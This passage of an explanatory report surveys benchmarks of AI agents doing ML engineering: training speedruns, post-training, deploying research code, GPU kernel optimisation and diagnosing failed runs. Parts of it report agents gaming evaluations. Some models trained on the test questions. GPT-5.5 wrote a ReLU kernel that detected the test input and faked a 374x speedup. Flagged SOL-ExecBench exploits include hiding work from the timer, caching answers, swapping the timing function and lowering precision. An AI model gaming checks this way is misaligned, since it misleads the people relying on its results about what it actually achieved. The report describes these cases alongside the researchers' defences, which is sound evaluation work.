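The test also put the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons dramatically, because the curves had flattened. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting code, which probably left fewer easy improvements.

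Newer models probably do better. METR's test did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three in a related contest on the optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters. It gives the share of the gap between the starting score and the human record that each model closed in its best run:

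| Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in the first 24 hours and made the rest of its gain over the following week. This suggests that newer agents can keep finding improvements for longer, although none of the 18 models matched the human record.

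Converting these results into expenditure horizons would require knowing what the runs and the human record cost. The models may also have already known some of the improvements. When METR started agents from a 2024 record in the main speedrun, at least one applied later human improvements from memory. The newer models' lead over Opus 4.8 could partly reflect more recent training data.

### Good execution of a fixed plan

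An agent has more freedom in post-training than in the speedrun, because it has to choose the training method and find or create the data. In the PostTrainBench benchmark, an agent gets a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a test in a subject such as school mathematics or programming. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by the agent programs Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode.

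Lim and colleagues separate an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy is the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. Execution is everything else, such as fixing bugs, formatting data and setting the learning rate. Suppose the best possible score is 80, the agent's chosen strategy could reach 65 at most, and the agent scores 60. Better execution could recover only 5 of the missing 20 points, and the other 15 would require a different strategy.

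The agents executed their plans well. They prepared data, launched training, repaired failures and improved on the base model in all seven tests. In one attempt at school mathematics, Claude Code trained four versions in four hours and raised the score from 10% to 65%. Lim and colleagues could verify that training had started in only 900 of the 1,338 attempts, so their description of such execution as reliable seems a little generous.

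The agents rarely changed their strategy between one training run and the next, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Their first choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all of the model's parameters on worked examples, whereas Codex CLI usually chose a less compute-intensive method that adjusts only a small set. They kept to these methods even on a competition mathematics test where scores stayed close to zero.

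A person with ten hours and one chip might also stick to a first plan, so a low rate of change does not by itself show poor judgement. Lim and colleagues' follow-up experiments are stronger evidence. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba and ten hours on four chips. Working alone, the agent closed an average of 48.6% of the gap between the base model and Qwen's own post-trained version across three tests.

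They then added an experiment journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed the results. With these additions, the main agent closed 75.1% of the gap, but it still did not change its strategy. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming test, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as the reviewer had advised, but never ran it.

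Finally, Lim and colleagues had a person tell the agent to switch strategy partway through a run, and compared the result with what the agent achieved by continuing on its own from the same point with the same remaining budget. The switch gave a better score on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. The agent could carry out the new strategy well once told to, so a few minutes of an engineer's attention may help more than many extra hours of agent work.

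These follow-up results may not hold for newer models. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 had been less reliable in preliminary runs, where their scores varied widely or they trained on the test questions. Training on test questions makes a model look better without improving it, so an engineer who looked only at the final score would miss the problem.

### Stopping too early

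Agents also misjudge whether their work is finished. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get published research code running on a new machine. In each of the 51 tasks, the agent gets a paper, its code, a bare Linux machine and 10 to 60 minutes to set everything up. A hidden test then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments, such as a single pass of training.

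The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51% of all the tasks and 52% of the 25 AI and machine learning tasks. The researchers' own setup scripts passed every task, so all of them were possible. Stronger models have come out since, so the pass rate is probably out of date.

The type of failure may persist longer. In 102 of the 181 failures across the five models, the agent ended the session itself, often after running a check that was easier than the real task. For example, a library may load without errors while the training program that needs it still crashes. Giving the agent the right check in advance, as Anthropic advises, would catch this, but someone has to know what that check is and spend time writing it.

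### What the tests leave out

All these tests are small compared with a large training run. The speedrun uses eight chips and a single training script, while PostTrainBench and DeployBench's GPU tasks use one chip each. A contest with runs of under two minutes would probably not reveal a bug like the random-seed one in SmolLM3, which took two days of training to show up.

A benchmark built on a single public script also can't show how well agents cope with a company's large private codebase, its unwritten history, and colleagues who are changing the same code.

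METR's original paper listed several ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. The tasks have automatic scores and involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Work on a shared training cluster differs on all of these points. In the speedrun test, each agent had 32 H100 chips to itself. In a company, an agent that ran experiments as freely would take chips from other people's work, and a careless command could stop a run that had been going for weeks.

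Goals at work are also often unclear and may change. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) contrasts this kind of work with the self-contained tasks used in benchmarks. An engineer might be asked to make training faster, find that the data loader is the bottleneck, and then have to decide whether a small loss in model quality is acceptable. The speedrun has a fixed target loss, so agents don't have to make that last decision.

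Results from inside companies suggest that these differences matter a lot. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a time horizon of roughly three hours on that work. METR's highest figure is about nine times as long, although the two organisations used different tasks and ways of estimating human time. OpenAI's agents also had a much higher success rate at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

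## How do AI agents compare with expert engineers at optimising GPU kernels?

By late 2026, the best AI agent in a published comparison writes faster kernels than expert engineers, on average. Most models fall short of the experts, and even the best one does better when given an expert's design ideas. Published results range from a tenth of the speed the hardware allows to more than 60,000 times the speed of the original code, largely because researchers measure kernels against very different baselines.

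### What makes a kernel slow

To run a kernel, a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units and does calculations on it. Either part can hold the kernel back. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, calculate the shortest possible time as

T_min = max(operations / arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The roofline, expressed as a time, is the longer of the time a chip needs to move the data and the time it needs to do the arithmetic. One of the benchmark's tasks multiplies two matrices and adds a third. On an Nvidia B200 chip, moving the 126 megabytes involved takes about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so no kernel that does the same calculation can finish faster than that.

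Real kernels usually take longer, for several reasons:

- Memory traffic: the kernel moves more data than it needs to, often because its operations are not fused.
- Poor tiling: engineers cut matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast on-chip memory, so that it can use each tile many times before fetching the next. If the tiles are too small, the chip keeps fetching the same data again. If they are too large, there may be too few to keep the whole chip busy.
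- Idle units: the arithmetic units wait for data even though the memory link has capacity to spare. A better kernel loads the next tile while it works on the current one.

A profiler, a program that measures how busy each part of the chip is, helps show what limits a kernel's speed. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies a kernel as compute-bound if it uses more than 30% of the chip's arithmetic throughput. A kernel below that threshold is bandwidth-bound if it uses more than 30% of the memory throughput. If it uses less than 30% of both, it spends much of its time waiting.

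Sometimes the largest gain comes from changing the calculation. Muon, the update rule from the NanoGPT speedrun, applies five steps to each matrix of updates. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. Plain code rewrites the whole matrix at every step. An expert version combines the steps on smaller 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and updates the large one only twice, which gives the same answer apart from rounding.

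### The loop an agent runs

Li and colleagues give each agent a description of the task, a slow but correct PyTorch version, the input sizes and an empty function to fill in. (PyTorch is the standard software library for training models.) The agent then repeats a cycle, for up to 350 turns:

1. It reads the current code and measurements, guesses what is slowing the kernel down and edits the code.
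2. It compiles the new version and fixes any errors.
3. It runs the kernel on test inputs and compares the output with PyTorch's, within a set tolerance.
4. It times the kernel, and may run a profiler to see what still limits the speed.
5. It revises the code or tries another idea.

At the end, an evaluation program picks the fastest version that passed every test. Han and colleagues say human experts go through much the same cycle but lose time searching through large profiler reports and switching between debugging, analysis and coding.

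*KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) followed one agent through such a loop for eight hours as it optimised a kernel for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an H100 chip. The first working kernel ran at 4.6 teraflops (trillion operations per second). Switching to tensor cores, the chip's dedicated matrix units, and overlapping data loading with arithmetic raised this to 541. The agent then assigned one group of threads to load data and two groups to do the arithmetic, which raised it to 617. Changes to how the kernel waits for data and writes out its results brought it to 720, and a series of small refinements brought it to 766.

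The final kernel reached 77% of the chip's theoretical peak and was 3.2% faster than cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix kernel library. Nobody edited the agent's code, but the agent worked from a detailed playbook that people had written, which listed the techniques in order, with target profiler readings and the usual ways each technique fails. With the same playbook, a cheaper model, Kimi K3, passed 700 teraflops at a cost of a few dollars and then stalled at about 718.

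### Why the baseline decides the result

Many systems beat plain PyTorch. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems, from single operations to whole networks. On its middle level, which consists of short chains of operations, *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels that run 2.7 times as fast as PyTorch on average. But PyTorch itself takes an average of 21.6 times the minimum time the hardware allows on these problems, according to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes Nvidia's tool for calculating that minimum (the roofline). A kernel 2.7 times as fast would still take roughly eight times the minimum.

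Whether AI-written kernels beat PyTorch can depend on a single PyTorch setting. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices without using tensor cores, but one line of code makes it use them at slightly lower precision. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned this setting on and added stricter correctness tests. GPT-5.5's kernels went from 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch to 0.88 times, and none of the other six models beat PyTorch on average either. On the benchmark's middle level, the setting caused nearly all of the drop. The models had five independent tries at each problem and could not run or revise their code, so agents that can run and revise theirs should perform better.

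A compiler is a harder baseline because it already fuses some operations. *KernelAgent*, an agent system from the PyTorch team, produced kernels that ran 1.56 times as fast as those from PyTorch's compiler on KernelBench's single operations.

Vendor libraries are harder still to beat. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues report that a system from Cursor, the maker of the code editor, reached only 86% of cuBLAS's speed on matrix multiplication, although it beat cuBLAS by up to 9% on some small matrices. Kundu and colleagues' agent beat cuBLAS by 3.2% at one matrix size. Some of that gain came from saving work between repeated calls on the same data, so they don't claim that the agent's kernel is faster in general.

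KernelArc's results on SOL-ExecBench show that two baselines for the same kernel can be far apart. The second column of figures compares the kernel with PyTorch code that other agents had already optimised.

| Task | Speed relative to plain PyTorch | Speed relative to agent-optimised PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output projection | 1.40× | 1.06× |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, backward pass | 291× | 1.13× |
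| Attention in 4-bit numbers | 1,327× | 43.8× |
| Paged attention | 61,973× | 144× |

The mixture-of-experts kernel is 13% faster than competent code. Its speedup over the original code is much larger because the original handled 256 parts of the layer one after another.

SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel by how close it comes to the roofline:

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

Here T_k is the kernel's running time and T_b is the running time of the agent-optimised code, which serves as the baseline. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the roofline, the minimum time the hardware allows. For example, if the roofline is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. Across the benchmark, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware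 limit.

As of August 2026, KernelArc ranked first on the public leaderboard for all five tasks its developers tried, out of the benchmark's 235. The benchmark's baseline comes from agents, so ranking first doesn't show that KernelArc beats human experts.

### Agents against expert kernels

Two benchmarks directly compare agents' kernels with kernels that engineers wrote for real use. Their conclusions differ, mainly because one tested a much stronger model.

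Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built Atrex-Bench from records of Alibaba's servers running models for users. It has 30 operators (operations such as attention) in 440 combinations of input sizes, and weights each operator by its share of chip time. The five heaviest operators account for about 64% of the weight. Of the six agents tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best.

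On the typical operator, GPT-5.5's kernel was 3.06 times as fast as the compiler's and 0.85 times as fast as the production kernel. Opus 4.7's kernel was only 2.29 times as fast as the compiler's but almost matched the production kernel, at 0.99 times its speed. Measured against the roofline and weighted by chip time, GPT-5.5 scored 10.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 5.9%.

GPT-5.5's kernels reached a median of 12.9% of the roofline and 0.85 times the speed of the production kernels, which suggests that the production kernels reach only about 15% of the roofline. The 10.7% therefore does not mean that experts' kernels run ten times as fast as the agents'. This is a rough calculation from medians, and the gap between the agents' kernels and production kernels may be wider on the operators that use the most chip time. The agents did much worse on compute-bound operators, which need careful tiling and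 scheduling. Opus 4.7 reached a median of 20.7% of the roofline on memory-bound operators and 0.9% on compute-bound ones.

Atrex-Bench was also hard for reasons that have little to do with kernels in general. The agents had to use FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in their training data, and most of the experiments ran on a non-Nvidia chip. Agents should do better with more common languages and Nvidia chips.

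Yang and colleagues built a specialised agent whose kernels beat the hand-tuned production kernels on both attention operators in their case study. The agent had a library of 298 reference kernel files and 244 optimisation documents, and it restarted with a partly cleared memory when it got stuck. Much of the library came from human experts, so the result shows that agents can apply expert knowledge when they are given it.

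D2K-Bench, published in October 2026, tests newer models on Nvidia's B200. It has 26 tasks, each with an expert kernel from a system such as vLLM, SGLang or FlashAttention. Every model tried each task twice, once alone and once with written guidance on the expert's design but none of the expert's code. The table shows the speed of the models' kernels relative to the expert kernels, converted from the benchmark's scores.

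| Model | Alone | With design guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 include a penalty for tasks they failed. The other three models produced correct kernels for all 26.

Without help, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that ran 15% faster than the experts', while the next-best model's were about 40% slower. The lead may somewhat overstate Astra's skill, because the agents knew exactly which input sizes the test would use and could tune for them, whereas library engineers usually have to support many more. On the other hand, the agents had to write in Triton, which gives less control over the chip than the lowest-level languages. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded GPT-6 Astra.

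### What people add

Even Astra's kernels became 24% faster with the expert's design. Li and colleagues split the expert's guidance into the algorithm, the flow of data, and low-level techniques such as overlapping loading with arithmetic. Most of Astra's gain came from the algorithm. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the low-level techniques than from the data flow. The algorithm helped most on average across the three models. Agents therefore still miss some good designs that they can build once someone describes them, as they did with post-training strategies.

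A 2026 kernel contest for the MLSys conference compared people and agents by allowing both assisted and fully autonomous entries. It used kernels from FlashInfer, a library for running language models. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Baidu team entered the contest and ran both kinds of system on the same five kernels. It reports speeds relative to FlashInfer's own kernels.

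| Kernel | Agents assisted by people | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Index selection for sparse attention | 18.05× | 3.81× |
| Gated delta network, reading the prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated delta network, generating text | 1.12× | 0.83× |

The agents wrote the code, interpreted the profiler's output and proposed experiments, so the people did not need to write the kernels themselves. The people built the programs that tested and timed each candidate kernel, decided which candidates to keep, wrote reusable instructions, and picked good reference kernels from public libraries. When the agents stalled, the people switched between GPT and Claude models, changed the programming language, or had several agents debate the problem.

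The people probably added less than the comparison suggests. The autonomous agents ran in a different framework and had only 10 to 40 rounds. On three of the five kernels, their fastest version came in the last round, so they might have kept improving. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) also describes a mixture-of-experts kernel, generated by agents without hand-written GPU code, that scored 1.71× in the contest's official evaluation, compared with 1.68× for the best entry in the assisted track.

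A person can help an agent without supplying any technical knowledge. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) first built an autonomous agent to match the speed of FlashAttention-3, an expert-written attention kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The agent had profiler summaries, documentation and a list of 16 techniques to try. After 62 hours and $660 of model use, it had stalled at half of FlashAttention-3's speed.

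They then gave a general coding agent the same task and had a person ask it short questions, such as whether a measured gain was just noise, or whether a supposed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. This agent reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed. Longer campaigns produced kernels 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as its successor for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Over the project, the person sent 162 messages, typically a sentence or two long, while the agents made about 11,500 tool calls.

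The questions may not explain the whole difference. The autonomous agent started a new session at every step and a fixed program chose which technique it should try, while the second agent could choose its own approach. Both agents needed little human attention, whereas Oliaro and colleagues say expert teams need months to write such a kernel for each new generation of chips. But the agents had the advantage that FlashAttention's designs were already public, and the models may have learned them in training.

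### How kernels pass tests without doing the work

An agent that optimises for a score sometimes raises it without making the kernel faster. GPT-5.5 did this with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard test uses only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The model wrote a kernel that checked for the test input's size and returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speed-up of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues catch this by repeating the test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

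When Lin and colleagues ran agents on SOL-ExecBench, their checks flagged 14.5% of submissions for such exploits. The main kinds, with the defences they added, were:

- Hiding work from the timer, for example by running it on another thread. The test program counts threads and forbids parallel streams of work on the chip.
- Saving the answer during the correctness test and returning it during timing. The program copies the inputs to new memory addresses for each run and tests correctness on several random inputs.
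- Replacing the timing function with a false one. The program checks that the function is still at its original address.
- Calculating at lower precision than the task requires. The program applies tighter error limits.

A language model also reads the code for tricks that these checks miss, and a person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

A time below the roofline is another warning sign, but it does not prove cheating. In D2K-Bench, some legitimate Muon kernels beat the limit calculated from the PyTorch version because they did less arithmetic. Someone has to read the code to tell a legitimate speedup from cheating.

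Unintentional errors can also pass the tests. Shui and colleagues discovered after submitting their index-selection kernel that it occasionally gave wrong results. The standard test runs only three random trials, which often missed the rare inputs that caused the error. Running more trials on every candidate would have slowed the search too much, so they recommend running them only as a final check on suspicious or important kernels.

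A kernel can also pass every isolated test and still fail inside a model. Zeng and colleagues describe a convolution kernel that was faster in isolation but made the full model slower. The isolated test fetched its inputs from main memory, but in the model the previous layer had left them in the chip's fast cache, so the new kernel's way of reading memory no longer helped. Another kernel read beyond the end of its data, which did no harm in the test but could crash the full model.

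Memory use matters too, because training fills most of a chip's memory. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A faster kernel that needs more memory may force engineers to use a smaller batch or a slower parallel layout.

These problems are more serious in training than in serving, because a kernel that computes slightly wrong gradients can cause a silent error. Yet most benchmarks mainly test the calculations used to run a finished model. Only 46 of SOL-ExecBench's 235 problems cover the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters during training.

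### Gains in production

Companies have used AI to speed up kernels since at least 2025. That year, according to Oliaro and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with a language model, made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster. The 2026 cases cover more kinds of hardware and larger parts of the companies' software.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that optimises kernels for Meta's advertising models. The agent raised one model's inference throughput by over 60% on Nvidia chips. It raised another model's training throughput by over 25% on Meta's own MTIA chips, which would cut the time for a fixed amount of training by at least 20%. An earlier paper on the system, *KernelEvolve* (2025), reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads, and correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and hardware tested. Few engineers outside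 Meta write kernels for MTIA, so there may have been more room for improvement than on Nvidia chips.

Meta also says that the agent cuts kernel work from weeks of an expert's time to hours of automated search. This is the closest any of these sources comes to giving a speed-up factor for kernel engineering. If "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks and "hours" means eight, the factor is 10. But Meta gives no detailed timings, and the benchmarks compare the finished kernels without recording how long the experts took.

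Cursor and Nvidia ran their multi-agent system on all 235 SOL-ExecBench problems for three weeks, using 27 B200 chips. Its kernels were 38% faster on average than the agent-optimised PyTorch code and beat it on 63% of the problems. In the system's best-known result, an attention kernel ran 84% faster than FlashInfer's hand-optimised version. When Lin and colleagues put this kernel into SGLang, a program for serving models, the wait for the first word of an answer fell by about 3%. This kind of attention takes up 2–5% of the time needed to process a prompt, so even at 5%, an 84% faster kernel should cut that time by only 2.3%. Part of the measured 3% may therefore be noise.

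In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously rewritten and optimised the production kernels used to serve its models. The changes cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%, according to Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*, which draws on information from OpenAI's team. This is a large gain for software that OpenAI already had good reason to optimise, but OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of the inference and serving tasks that its researchers gave them in October.

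These companies chose which results to publish, and some sell the agents or chips involved. Their reports show that agents can produce large gains in real systems, but not how often they fail.

### What a faster kernel is worth

The value of a faster kernel depends on how much of the training time it takes up. If a kernel takes a share f of each training step and becomes s times as fast, the share of time saved is

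saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

If a kernel takes 5% of each training step, making it 1.25 times as fast cuts that to 4% of the original step time, so the run needs 1% fewer chip-hours. Arcee AI's Trinity Large used 2,048 chips for about 30 days, or 1.47 million chip-hours, so a 1% saving would be about 14,700 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is worth about $44,000, which would pay for about 295 hours of an expert's time at the $150 an hour METR used for the speedrun.

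The table applies the same 1.25-fold improvement to kernels of different importance.

| Kernel's share of each step | Chip-hours saved | Value at $3 per chip-hour | Expert time of equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59,000 | $177,000 | 1,180 hours |
| 5% | 14,700 | $44,000 | 295 hours |
| 0.5% | 1,500 | $4,400 | 29 hours |

If an expert spends three 40-hour weeks improving a kernel, the first two weeks are worth the effort, but the third is worth it only if several runs will use the kernel. On a run ten times as large, all three weeks would be worth it.

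An agent makes optimising the small kernels worthwhile even on the smaller run. Cursor's system used about 13,600 chip-hours for 235 problems, or 58 per problem. At the same price, that would cost about $170 per problem. The language model costs extra. The stalled FlashAttention agent, for example, used $660 on a single hard kernel. An engineer also has to check the result, and some attempts will fail. But the total is likely to be well below the $4,400 that the smallest improvement in the table would save.

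Saving 1% of a 30-day run brings the finish forward by only about seven hours, even though the money saved may be large. If the team delayed the launch by three weeks to wait for the faster kernel, the model would arrive later than without it. Teams therefore gain most when they do this work alongside other preparations, or add new kernels during the run as ByteDance's engineers did.

A company without agents would have good reason to pay experts to optimise its few most important kernels, but it would probably leave many of the others unoptimised. In Alibaba's serving data, the 20 least important of the 30 operators take up about 20% of the chip time. If training has a similar pattern and agents could make all 20 operators 1.25 times as fast, that would save about 4% of a training run's chip-hours.

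## Can AI agents find out why a training run failed or diverged?

AI agents can often find out why a training run failed or diverged if the cause is in the code and the logs contain the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 78% on a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days. Agents have done much worse on hardware faults and on failures with several causes, but those tests used older models. There seems to be no published experiment in which engineers diagnosed the same failed training runs with and without agents, so nobody has measured how much agents speed up this work. Ordinary software already recovers from most crashes, so the failures left for people and agents are the hardest to explain.

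### How training runs fail

Large runs fail often because one failed machine stops thousands of working ones. Every chip has to finish its share of an update before the next update can start. The table lists the main kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the engineer sees | How the engineer finds the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed hardware | The job stops with an error message | Read the message, test the machine it names |
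| Hang | The job stops making progress, without an error | Compare what every process was doing when it stopped |
| Slow machine | Every update takes longer | Time the same calculation on every machine |
| Silent data corruption (a chip miscalculates) | An odd or undefined loss, or nothing at all | Repeat a calculation with a known answer on groups of machines |
| Numerical divergence | The loss rises and stays high | Rerun from a checkpoint with one setting changed |
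| Bad data | The loss jumps at a particular batch | Read the batch, then rerun without it |
| Logic error | Often nothing until someone evaluates the model | Compare the code's results with those of a version known to be correct |

A hang is hard to locate because it spreads. If one process fails to deliver its part of a result, the others wait for it, and soon every machine looks equally stuck. ByteDance's system collects each process's chain of function calls from when progress stopped. Nearly all the chains show the same wait, and the few that differ point to a machine or a small group of machines.

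Testing every machine separately for silent data corruption would be slow, and some faults appear only when machines work together. ByteDance's engineers therefore rerun a small version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose 64 machines are assigned positions in an 8-by-8 grid. The engineers first test all the rows at once, each as a separate group, and then do the same with the columns. If the third row and the fifth column give wrong results, the faulty machine is where they cross. Two rounds of testing replace 64 individual tests. But if two machines in different rows and columns are faulty, this method leaves four machines that could be at fault, and a chip that miscalculates only once a day may pass both rounds.

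Logic errors are usually easier to fix than to find. The SmolLM3 team fixed its random-seed bug with only a couple of lines of code. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examined 308 bugs that developers had fixed in three widely used frameworks, and 48% of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer. An agent that only writes the fix faster will save little time on bugs like these.

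People often use "debugging" to refer to three different jobs. Watching a run means noticing that something has gone wrong. Locating a fault means identifying the machine, batch or line of code responsible. Proving the cause means showing that removing the suspected cause stops the failure and restoring it brings the failure back. An engineer or an agent can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another.

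### Working through a divergence

Suppose a model is training on 1,024 chips. Each update takes 10 seconds, and the software saves a checkpoint every 250 updates. The loss has been steady at about 2.0, but shortly after update 50,180 it climbs above 5 and stays there.

The engineer starts with the records. One of the most useful is the gradient norm, which measures the size of the change that the latest batch is asking for. The gradient has one number for each parameter, and the norm is

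‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

In this example, the gradient norm jumps from 0.3 to 40 at update 50,180, about ten updates before the loss begins to rise. The engineer checks which layer's gradient grew first and whether one chip's values differ from the rest. They also look for hardware warnings, read the text in the batches around the jump, and list every change to the code or settings since the run last trained normally.

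Next they choose the checkpoint from update 50,000, which is 180 updates before the jump and whose parameters and optimiser state look normal. The engineer reruns the job from there to update 50,250 without changing anything, which takes 42 minutes. If the jump doesn't return, an intermittent hardware fault becomes more likely, although some training code gives slightly different results each time even on healthy chips. If the jump returns at the same update, the likelier causes are the data, the settings, the code, or a chip that makes the same mistake every time.

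In this case it returns. The engineer now makes four more reruns, each with a single change:

- moving the job to different machines
- skipping the batches around the jump
- lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update
- doing the arithmetic in the suspicious layer at higher precision

Only higher precision prevents the jump. As a last check, the engineer restores the lower precision and sees the jump come back.

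| Step | Engineer's time | Time on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records, code changes and data | 90 minutes | None |
| Choose a checkpoint and plan the tests | 30 minutes | None |
| Rerun without changes | 5 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Rerun four times, with one change each | 20 minutes | 167 minutes |
| Restore the suspected cause and rerun | 5 minutes | 42 minutes |

The whole investigation takes about 2.5 hours of thought and 4.2 hours of computing. At $3 per chip-hour, the six reruns cost about $12,800.

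An agent that did all the thinking five times as fast would cut the total from 6.7 hours to 4.7, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. A better first guess would save more time. If the agent also read the code, suspected the precision immediately and needed three reruns instead of six, the investigation would take about 2.6 hours, a speed-up of 2.6 times. Each poor guess adds another 42 minutes, however quickly the agent makes it.

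Running the tests side by side would also save time, but only if the team had a second cluster of the same size. On fewer chips, the engineer would have to change the batch size or the parallel layout, and the failure might not appear.

The final rerun shows that the failure depends on low precision in that layer, but a bug elsewhere could still be making the values grow too large for the low-precision format. Lowering the learning rate gives weaker evidence, because it can suppress many kinds of divergence without revealing the cause.

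Google had a related problem with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, whose loss spiked about 20 times. In its 2022 report, Google's team said it restarted training from about 100 updates before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, after which the spike did not return. When the team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike appeared. The spikes occurred only when a certain batch was combined with a certain state of the model, so an engineer who changed one factor at a time could have blamed the data alone.

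Teams often stop investigating before they have proved what went wrong. A cluster of 1,024 chips costs about $3,000 an hour whether or not the run is making progress, and skipping some data or lowering the learning rate may be enough to get it going again. Stopping there is often sensible, but the same fault may come back later in the run or in the next one.

### The human record: OPT-175B and Llama 3

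Meta published a paper on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2022, along with the engineers' logbook, an unusually open record of people diagnosing training failures before coding agents existed. The run used 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines, and Meta estimated that there were also over 70 automatic restarts.

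The loss also diverged repeatedly. Most of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small gradients. The training code therefore multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and cut the factor whenever a value became too large to represent. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor crashed towards zero and the values in the model's last layer spiked. They learned to lower the learning rate and restart from a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1.

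Early in the run, the engineers also lowered the limit on gradient size, which helped. They tried a simpler update rule too, but switched back when progress stalled. They found warning signs and remedies that worked, but the record does not prove what caused each divergence.

Two years later, Meta's report on Llama 3 described a much larger run with far less manual work. Over 54 days, the training of the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for instance to update firmware or change settings. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU problems alone accounted for about 59%. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and silent data corruption 6.

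The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Even a 10% loss would be 5.4 days across 466 interruptions, or about 17 minutes each on average. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. This count isn't directly comparable with OPT's 35 manual restarts, because an engineer can restart a job with one command, but the difference is large given that this run used 16 times as many chips.

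Wan and colleagues cite Meta as reporting a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and those caused by software bugs. If hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, it failed about every four hours.

The Llama 3 record also gives a rough estimate of how often other runs will stop. If each chip accounts for one interruption every M hours, a run on N chips stops about every M/N hours. Llama 3 had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips, so M is about 50,700 hours, or nearly six years. A run on 2,048 similar chips, the number Arcee AI used for Trinity Large, would then stop about once a day. This estimate assumes that interruptions from software bugs increase in proportion to the number of chips, which is only approximately true.

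### What conventional automation already handles

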